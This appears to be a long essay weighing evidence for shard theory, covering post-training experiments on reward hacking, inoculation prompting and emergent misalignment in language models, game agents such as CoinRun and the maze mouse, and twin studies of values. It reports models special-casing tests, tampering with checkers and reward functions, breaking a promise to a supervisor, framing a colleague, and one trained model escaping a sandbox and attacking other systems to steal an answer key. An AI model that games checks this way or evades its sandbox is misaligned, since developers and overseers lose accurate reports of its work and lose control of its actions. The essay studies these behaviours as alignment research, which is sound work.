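Commenters on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a forum copy of Turner's post, disagreed about how much this difference matters. One thought the evidence counted against pure reward optimizers but favoured partial fitness-seekers. Another saw little practical difference, since a deployed model normally has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that developers who expected a pure reward optimizer would have different priorities, such as protecting the reward function from tampering.

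They also struggled to classify a case in which an AI had to make a program run faster and altered the timer instead. Anyone using such a case as evidence for or against shard theory should decide beforehand whether the timer is part of the reward signal or the task.

### The same scope for both sides

Anyone who dismisses unfavourable post-training results as out of scope can't count favourable ones as evidence. If a yes-or-no result is irrelevant, it must be equally probable under shard theory and a rival theory. The opposite result must then also be equally probable under both, so it would have been irrelevant too.

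If the contextual values of language models can support shard theory, as Pope argues, then a language model that pursued its grader's approval in every context would have to count against it. A shard theorist could instead say that models with so much pretraining aren't the learners the theory describes, but could then no longer cite their contextual values as support.

Turner accepts the risk of being proved wrong more openly, and in a 2025 post on TurnTrout says what result from a language model would refute the prediction. Turner also counts as support an experiment in which Claude almost never tampered with its reward function. But Turner wants to rule out imitation of stories about AI before blaming reinforcement for a reward optimizer, and favourable results need the same control. A model that leaves its reward function alone may be imitating the well-behaved assistants in its pretraining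 text, or following earlier training in honesty, and neither would show that reward had led it to value anything other than reward.

Critics who agree with Byrnes that a language model's friendliness is weak evidence about future agents should apply the same standard to its cheating, and show that it came from reinforcement before treating it as evidence about those agents. The model could have learned to cheat from pretraining, since people cheat and write about it. Comparing the model with its base model would help, because an increase in cheating during RLVR is harder to attribute to pretraining than the mere presence of cheating.

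A shard theorist can still argue that language models can't test particular claims. Ordinary post-training lacks the conditions for concepts and values to develop together, so its results shouldn't count for or against the claim that they do. But it does supply rewards on varied tasks, and the theorist can't dismiss the effects of those rewards just because the conditions for joint development are missing.

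## What have post-training experiments shown so far?

Several research teams have changed which behaviour post-training reinforces, or the reasoning that precedes that behaviour, and then measured how the model behaves in other situations. Most used supervised fine-tuning, which updates the model in nearly the same way as reinforcement learning, so their experiments can still show which parts of an answer training strengthens. They can't show what happens when a model's own preferences influence which behaviour gets reinforced, because the researchers chose the examples.

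### Honest answers that teach cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made a model cheat more by training it on examples in which it never cheated. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the wrong test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails this test, so to pass it the model has to add a special case for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

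The researchers first collected answers under a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. It told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They then trained one copy of the model on the honest answers with the instruction still in place, and another with the instruction deleted, a step they call re-contextualization.

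The copy that kept the instruction hacked less than before on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained without it hacked significantly more, although every final answer in its training data was honest.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer seems to explain this. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In the example about the smallest number, the model considered a workaround and then wrote the honest function. Such reasoning is just a response to the instruction when the instruction is in place, but deleting it teaches the model to reason this way unprompted.

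An invented example shows how this can outweigh the honest answers. Suppose a model considers hacking on 20% of problems and goes through with it half of those times, so it hacks 10% of the time. If training makes it consider hacking on 60% of problems but go through with it only 30% of those times, it hacks 18% of the time. A model that already considers hacking 90% of the time and usually goes through with it can't consider it much more often, so the same training should make it hack less.

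Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. Every model still hacked more than a copy trained with the instruction in place. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect comes from a hidden signature in the text that only GPT-4o-mini can detect.

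Turner said the result supported the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still teach the wrong thing, but acknowledged that this prediction had not been very precise. In 2022, Turner withdrew the claim that a similar idea is true in general, and this experiment doesn't quite re-establish that claim.

One reply to the post explains why. Training on an answer will almost certainly make the written reasoning before it more likely, because that reasoning is part of the text the model learns to produce. Training is less certain to strengthen the hidden computation behind the text, because gradient updates tend to make whatever change most easily raises the probability of those words, and that could involve a different computation. The experiment tests the effect on written reasoning, not the effect on hidden computation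 that shard theory depends on.

Turner also wrote that few people before 2022 had thought the reasons for an action control how a model generalizes. Oliver Daniels, a commenter, disagreed, arguing that work on goal misgeneralization and deceptive AI was already about systems that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Somebody else saw a difference, because in those cases the wrong goal helps to earn the reward, whereas GPT-4o-mini's thoughts about cheating did not help it write honest code. Those thoughts resemble the blue wall in the juice example, which gains weight only because it was there when the reward arrived.

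Earlier experiments had also produced bad behaviour from correctly labelled data, usually by changing the circumstances between training and testing. Azarbal and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same source. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post thought the circumstances had still changed, because the researchers had filtered hacks out of the training answers but not the test answers.

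The experiment is good evidence against the view that a developer only has to grade outcomes correctly. It is much weaker evidence for shard theory over the selection account, which could also explain the result, since a character who keeps looking for ways round a test is more likely to cheat. Azarbal agreed that training on the honest code without the reasoning would be very informative. If hacking still rose, the written reasoning could not be the whole explanation. The team doubts that re-contextualization explains why commercial models cheat.

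### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Azarbal and colleagues deleted a request to cheat before training. In inoculation prompting, developers instead add a request for the unwanted behaviour to training examples that contain it, and leave the request out when they use the model. Two teams published papers on the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals.

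The method also worked when the two habits never occurred together. Tan and colleagues trained the model on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to the Spanish examples only, it reliably answered in French.

The update rule from the juice example may explain why. There, an active detector's weight grew by the step size times 1 − p, where p was the probability that the learner already gave to the action. Imitation follows the same formula. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, a Spanish example changes the weight by 0.99 times the step size. If an instruction has already raised that probability to 98%, the example changes the weight by 0.02 times the step size, about fifty times less. Tan and colleagues explain their results similarly: the instruction makes the Spanish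 less surprising, so training does less to change the model in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen base model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of their four instructions, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had apparently learned how to follow a request and lay out code without learning to cheat. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts can't by itself explain the result.

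The method also made a small Gemma model less likely to agree with users' wrong answers, and made a Qwen model trained on rude Reddit replies less abusive. In another test, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores in training and low ones afterwards. A Llama model lost accuracy by relying on this cue, and the best instruction recovered most of that loss.

These experiments bear on the thesis that a shard's goals are defined in terms of concepts in the learner's world model. If that is true, an instruction's meaning should matter more than its wording. Tan and colleagues found some support for this when they taught a model to answer in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". An instruction that relied on one of these invented associations worked only after the model had learned the association. But Wichers and colleagues found that one of their sycophancy instructions,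 "Behave as if the above solution is correct", became much less effective when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond". The two versions mean nearly the same thing, although the second might apply only to what the model writes.

The surprise explanation is also incomplete. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the Qwen base model, none of the instructions elicited cheating before training, yet some still worked as inoculations. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to elicit bad medical advice and similar behaviour, possibly because the models refuse harmful requests.

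In all these experiments, training on identical answers has different effects depending on the prompt, so a theory based only on outputs can't be right. Shard theory explains this naturally, because it implies that training ties behaviour to the circumstances in which it occurred. The selection account explains it too, because a Spanish answer is no longer evidence that the Assistant prefers Spanish if an instruction asked for Spanish. These results would have been fairly likely under both accounts, so they give little reason to prefer one over the other.

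### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment shows that a model can learn more than its training examples contain. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, with no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests and gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

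Neither secure code nor insecure code that the user had asked for, say for a class on computer security, had this effect. Tan and colleagues treat that request as a kind of inoculation. They also found that adding a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, while the model still learned to write insecure code.

Shard theory ties values to contexts, so whether this breadth is evidence against it depends on what counts as the context. If the context is only coding requests, training on insecure code should produce insecure code and not advice about hitmen. But every training example was also a user talking to an assistant. An update strengthens whatever was active, so it can tie harmful behaviour both to coding requests and to talking with a user.

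A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two detectors feed into a single computation for harming the user. One is active for coding requests and the other whenever the model answers a user. Before training, the probability of harm is 0.25%, or −6 on the logistic scale. Training on insecure code raises it to 80%, or about 1.4. Both detectors are active in every training example, so each gains half of the increase, about 3.7. When the user asks about something other than code, only the detector for answering users is active, so the total is −2.3 and the probability of harm is about 9%.

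Under these assumptions, a model should misbehave in a wide range of situations, but less so the less they resemble its training data. Betley and colleagues found this pattern. Their GPT-4o model gave more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as Python code. In another experiment, they trained a model on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, again deleting the instruction from the training data. The trained model misbehaved most when their questions had the same format as that data.

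The calculation also predicts that examples of good behaviour should narrow the effect. If half the examples contain secure code, those examples weaken the detectors that are active in both halves. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data like this, with 6,000 insecure programs that followed an odd trigger phrase and 6,000 secure ones that did not. The model misbehaved only when the phrase was present. Training can therefore confine a broad disposition to a narrow context if the data include examples of good behaviour outside that context.

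Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. The number of contexts an adapter affects depends on how common the pattern that activates it is, not on its rank, so even a rank-one adapter can change the model's behaviour almost everywhere if that pattern is present in almost every conversation.

Emergent misalignment is therefore compatible with shard theory, but the theory gets little credit for it, because nobody used it to predict beforehand which features of a coding request would count as the context. The selection account explains the breadth more directly, as the result of selecting a malicious character. That account has more trouble explaining why Tan and colleagues could also produce emergent misalignment with only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It isn't obvious why a character with odd tastes in music should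 be malicious.

The model's state before fine-tuning clearly matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour varied a good deal between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning predicted some of this variation. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier post-training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family that learned some ways to cheat on coding problems readily used others they had not been trained on. Qwen 3 models did so to a significant extent only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat.

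Zhang and colleagues also tested something close to path dependence by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They looked for a version of the model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and didn't find a strong example. This counts slightly against the claim that the course of training determines a model's values. But a learning schedule changes the size and timing of the updates, while shard theory is more about which experiences the learner has and in what order.

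### Does cheating show that a model wants reward?

Researchers often call it "reward hacking" when a model cheats, which suggests that the model is after reward. Turner objects that the term covers two different things. One is specification gaming, in which a model passes a check without doing what the check was meant to test, for example by hard-coding the answers to a unit test. The other is reward optimization, in which a model pursues the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. In late 2025 Turner thought that nearly all the cheating observed so far was specification gaming, which the 2022 essay had made no claim about.

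The main evidence on tampering at that time came from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually into modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. We would expect a rate this low if Turner's essay is right. But a model could also pursue reward without tampering, by choosing every action for the sake of its score, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had experimental data on that.

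*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, also distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from gaming a task. A model that learns to flatter people because its reward model overrates flattery is exploiting a flawed reward, but it isn't gaming any task it was given. GPT-4o-mini's special cases gamed the task, although no flawed reward had favoured them. So a released model's cheating doesn't prove that its rewards taught it to cheat.

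The cheating may even have begun before the models received any reward. Wang (2026) built an environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its solution. Supervised fine-tuning taught models to cheat even when only a small fraction of the training examples showed cheating. To attribute cheating to reinforcement, we therefore need to know what the model was like just before reinforcement began.

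The commenter on Turner's 2025 post who saw signs of partial fitness-seekers thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 want, in some sense, to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. They sometimes try strange things that training never explicitly rewarded if these seem to count as solving the task, which can include tampering with the test code. The commenter described this tendency as one shard among several, probably active only in certain kinds of coding, and didn't expect o3 to seize its reward signal if it could. But if the trend continued, it could make reinforcement learning dangerous for much the same reasons as reward optimization would.

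In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat through reinforcement in the company's own training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. This is much closer to the setting of shard theory than the fine-tuning experiments are, because the models learned from their own attempts.

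The effect is less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They rewarded the models for passing tests on hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled.

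In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings. In another, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers trained each model twice with different random seeds. Most of the increase in misbehaviour came from a test in which a model can frame a colleague.

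| Model trained on the documents | Overall misalignment score | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The gap between 65% and 39% is what one would expect if accidents of training affect a model's values, though two runs are too few to show how large such differences usually are. Reward can't explain all of the misbehaviour. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misalignment even with the cheats disabled. In the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models, the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

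Golechha and colleagues also found a parallel to the perfect-labels experiment. When they penalised a model for drifting from its starting point, it still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning often read as if it were solving the problem. The model misbehaved less on other tests in these runs than in runs where it reasoned openly about the cheat. This fits the idea that training spreads whatever reasoning accompanies a reward. However, the penalty also limits how much a model can change, and that alone might have reduced the misbehaviour.

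None of these experiments directly measured whether the models wanted reward. Højmark and colleagues addressed this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of Python code and the model's developer prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the same style. If the copy that believes graders reward the style uses it 80% of the time, and the copy that believes the developer prefers it uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both graders and developer should have a gap near zero, and one that follows the developer should have a negative gap.

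They applied this test to successive versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. Because all these versions came from the same run, pretraining alone can't explain the growth. To check the method, the team measured a GPT-OSS model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

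The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Beliefs about what graders reward affected whether o3 kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. This provides some of the data that Turner found missing in 2025, although the method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

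In the most extreme case so far, reported by Anthropic in August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew were open to cheating (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function, and it gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, so reinforcement very probably caused the change.

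Together with the results from o3, this is strong evidence against Chan's broad thesis that the reward function is a poor guide to an agent's goals, at least when many of the checks are flawed. It also weakens the support Turner drew from the 2024 study, because some kinds of reinforcement evidently remove Claude's reluctance to tamper.

But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a rewarding way to misbehave, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. A shard theorist could say that training had built a powerful shard for satisfying graders, which stays inactive when there is no grader. A single-minded reward optimizer would also have no reason to cheat where cheating brings no reward, so Hacker-Opus's good behaviour in those tests fits both descriptions.

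The stolen answer key also does not show whether Hacker-Opus would choose reward over the task, as a reward optimizer in Turner's sense must. When the task is to get the right answers, a model that steals them may be pursuing the score, or it may treat the theft as a way to finish the task.

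## What do game agents and people show instead?

An agent that learns a video game from random weights has never read about rewards, cheating or AI, so its goals must come from its training and the design of its network rather than from text. People, the theory's main example, are the other obvious source of evidence.

### Learning the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple games and then moved the object that had earned them rewards. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end, still avoiding the obstacles.

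The coin itself seems to have had very little influence on the agent's behavior. An agent that ignores coins still runs into some by accident, so researchers need a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and a normally trained agent 59.1%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it got stuck less often.

More varied training largely prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made a large difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then went to coins anywhere.

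Another game is closer to the juice story. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. It occasionally tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already had. Keys had regularly led to reward in training, and the agent kept pursuing them when extra keys no longer did.

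These results are weaker evidence against the view that agents pursue reward than they may seem. An agent that wanted reward, but had only seen coins at the end of a level, could not have known whether the reward came from getting the coin or from reaching the end. The results also fit one of the rival theories that Udell named, in which an agent learns to value a single random stand-in for reward.

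A further CoinRun experiment is more informative because it shows that training can produce a prediction of reward without producing an agent that acts on it. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is coming. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times, leaving the position its critic rated most highly. The actor doesn't use the critic's predictions when choosing moves, so it didn't knowingly turn down a reward.

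### The mouse and the cheese

In one of the mazes from the same project, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study Turner supervised, examined a network trained on this task with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. The network has 3.5 million weights. It has no memory, so it chooses each step from a single image of the maze.

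When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and in some mazes it reached neither. This is harder to explain with a single stand-in for reward than the CoinRun result is. Turner pointed out that going to the corner region wasn't enough to get the reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. But going to the corner and then to any cheese nearby worked very well, so training did little to weaken the network's attraction to the corner.

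The team collected 5,239 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. It made over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese", but was still wrong in about one maze in six.

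The distance between the cheese and the corner was the most useful for prediction. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other distances lowered it by less than one percentage point. The closer the cheese was to the corner, its old location, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Shard theory predicts this kind of context-dependence.

Mini and colleagues also thought that cheese attracted the mouse more when it was close in a straight line, even when the path was long. An efficient planner would consider only the number of steps. This evidence is shakier, because leaving out the straight-line distance made no difference to accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. In a comparison of 13 related networks, the distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

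### Changing where the mouse goes

The network turns the image into channels, grids of numbers that roughly preserve the layout of the maze. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each with 16 rows and 16 columns. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it.

To test whether the network used these channels, the team replaced their values with values from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases, although it shouldn't have changed at all if the channels carried only the cheese's location. The contrast was smaller when averaged over every square, where the replacement changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when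 it was the same. The team acknowledged that these results were somewhat weaker than expected.

Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a large positive value often steered the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

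Another method affected the two attractions separately. The team recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then largely ignored the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the corner drew the mouse further into the corner, and making both changes at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese pattern didn't make the mouse more attracted to cheese, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't make it avoid the corner.

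### Did the team find shards?

Turner later wrote that the team had "looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them". The theory had suggested looking for several goals, each active in certain situations, and asking which previously rewarded situations resembled the present maze. Turner had not yet worked out how much of the project's success to credit to the theory.

The team members recorded their predictions as they worked, and in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout invited readers to make their own before seeing the findings. This reduces the risk of hindsight bias, but some of the team's expectations were wrong. They expected the mouse to have a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed mazes where it went to neither as exceptions. They later decided that its goals were more complicated.

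One reader asked why the cheese channels should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when they might only record where the cheese is. Turner replied that motivation must be made of simpler computations that aren't themselves motivations, and that a signal which attracts the mouse to a place is one of them. He is right, but detecting cheese is still different from being attracted to it. A child who forgets that there is juice in the fridge stops going to the fridge, although she likes juice as much as before. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network detected without changing its attraction to cheese.

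Critics have also called shard theory a new name for what many machine learning researchers already assume, that networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Turner answered that people who say this usually mean a collection of shallow statistical rules. Shard theory is about how heuristics build on one another until they form an intelligent agent, and about the order in which those heuristics develop.

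The maze study supports part of Turner's answer. A simple rule such as "move towards the cheese" would leave the mouse stuck behind walls, but this network can often reach a location a researcher has chosen. Calling that a goal seems reasonable. The parts of the answer about development go beyond the evidence, because the team analysed a finished network and didn't watch its goals form.

One commenter attributed the mixture of goals to weak training, and predicted that a better learner or slightly more varied mazes would produce a mouse that just finds cheese. Turner replied that the network was already good at its training task, and that even a network trained with cheese across a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the corner. Turner agreed that scattering the training cheese around the whole maze might produce a mouse closer to one that only seeks cheese.

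### Goals that share the same parts

If goals are separate sets of computations, researchers should be able to find and change them one at a time. Later work suggests this isn't always possible. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that had to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. Each of its main channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths.

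The agent also kept to the old order when it no longer had a reason to. In a maze without locks, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. But when the researcher added 4.8 to every number in one layer, it went for the green key first 94% of the time. Changes like this push the network into states it doesn't normally reach, so they may not show how it usually chooses.

Such a network could still contain shards, since the definition of a shard requires only a set of computations, not a separate part. But shards would be very hard to count, which makes Chan's complaint that there is no procedure for identifying them more serious.

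*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to find goals in an agent with about five million weights. The agent played Craftax, a survival and exploration game where it had to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher trained simple detectors to read the agent's current goal from its internal activity. These detectors did no better than ones that saw only the state of the game, so they gave no evidence that the network represented its goals explicitly.

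Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. The researcher compared this to strengthening a shard that becomes active under certain conditions, but considered the evidence inconclusive. The agent seemed to have reflexes for particular goals, but no general ability to plan towards an arbitrary one.

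The transplants also show that the attribution problem in language models can arise without text. The original agent had already learned many of these behaviours because they helped it earn its usual rewards. Later training may therefore have strengthened existing behaviour, as post-training does on the selection account, although here reward had built the earlier behaviour too.

### Planning inside a network

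Shard theory also says that shards influence a planner, and there is now good evidence that reinforcement can build a planner. The evidence comes mainly from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and the player has to plan ahead.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) examined a network that had learned Sokoban by a model-free method. Many of its channels represent future moves. A high value at one location means that a box there will later be pushed in a particular direction. The network builds its plan by extending these values forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If the path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace it. The paper describes this as a form of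 backtracking.

More computation before the first move improves the network's plan. Showing the network the opening position ten times before it moves raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of this kind of network, also found that the plan improved with more computation. Bush and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the plan affects behaviour. When they edited a Sokoban agent's internal plan, the agent followed the altered route instead of the shorter one it would normally have taken.

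These studies add to the evidence from Wang and colleagues' two-step task that a model-free method can train a network to plan. They don't confirm that shards bid for plans, because all of a Sokoban agent's plans serve the same task, and the maze network has competing attractions but hasn't been shown to plan. Testing that claim would require a network that plans and has competing attractions, and a way to measure how each attraction changes the plan.

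### How earlier goals affect later ones

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) came closer to the theory's claims about development. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

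Goals from the first stage still influenced the agents after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and the new feature much less, than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of its attractions to the object's colour and shape, and it trains until that sum is 3 on the logistic scale, which is about a 95% chance of approaching the object. Training on a black cross brings the attractions to black and to crosses to 1.5 each. A red cross then starts at 1.5, so training needs to add only 0.75 each to red and crosses.

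| Order of training | Black | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Both agents have had the same two goals, but they prefer different colours. If offered a black ring and a red ring, the first agent would choose the black one about 68% of the time, and the second about 32%.

This is the best evidence so far for path dependence in learners that start from scratch. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by simulating how a few quantities like those in the table change during training. They report that it predicts well, even for kinds of training history it was not fitted to. Udell wanted shard theorists to be able to make predictions like this. But Brown and Young drew on psychologists' models of associative learning, which already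 explain how an old association can prevent a new one from forming, so the experiment supports a claim that shard theory shares with those models.

The agents' preferences were also more orderly than the word "shard" might suggest. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and predicted the agent's choice between two objects from the difference in their scores. In about 90% of held-out pairs, this correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent with a single utility function would be expected to have a consistent ranking, although the scores may combine several learned attractions. The mazes also varied little except in their layout and objects, so preferences had little else to depend on.

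Reward alone also did not determine which features mattered. Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams' networks processed images in broadly similar ways, so a theorist would need to know a lot about the particular network and task to predict what the network would learn to value.

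These agents are close to the theory's starting point, which makes them very unlike the systems people want to predict. They have no language, and their concepts are things like "cross" or "top right". They can't learn that their rewards come from a training process, so they can't show whether that knowledge would change their goals. They also can't reflect on their goals and decide to protect or abandon one, as the diamond robot does.

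### Are people's values inherited?

People have language and can reflect on what they want, but genes may also shape their values, a complication that doesn't arise with maze agents. In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory was close to a "blank slate" view of human nature, and that twin and family studies contradicted it. These studies have found that many values are heritable, including moral, religious and political ones.

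Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest method,

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

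If identical twins' political views correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the estimated heritability is 0.4, which is close to Miller's figure for political values. Miller also cites a 2015 review of twin studies, with an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits.

Turner replied that heritability doesn't reveal how genes have their effect. Mathematical ability is heritable too, although our ancestors had no need for algebra and evolution probably didn't build it in. Genes might affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect. They might also act through reward, as in Pope's ice cream example.

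This is a good answer to the claim that heritable values must be inborn, but Miller made two other points that challenge it more. One is that genetic influence often grows with age. Miller says the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. A theory in which genes only set up some crude rewards before birth might predict a decline. But small differences in what children find rewarding could grow over time. A child who enjoys company slightly more than her brother does will seek it out more often, get more reward from it and become more sociable still.

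Miller's other point is harder to answer. Growing up in the same family typically has very little effect on how similar people are as adults, once researchers account for genes. Parents control much of the praise, treats and punishment that children receive, so if reward builds values, one might expect a shared home to matter more. A shard theorist can say that two children experience the same home differently, or that friends matter more than parents. Either explanation could be true, but shard theory did not predict either one.

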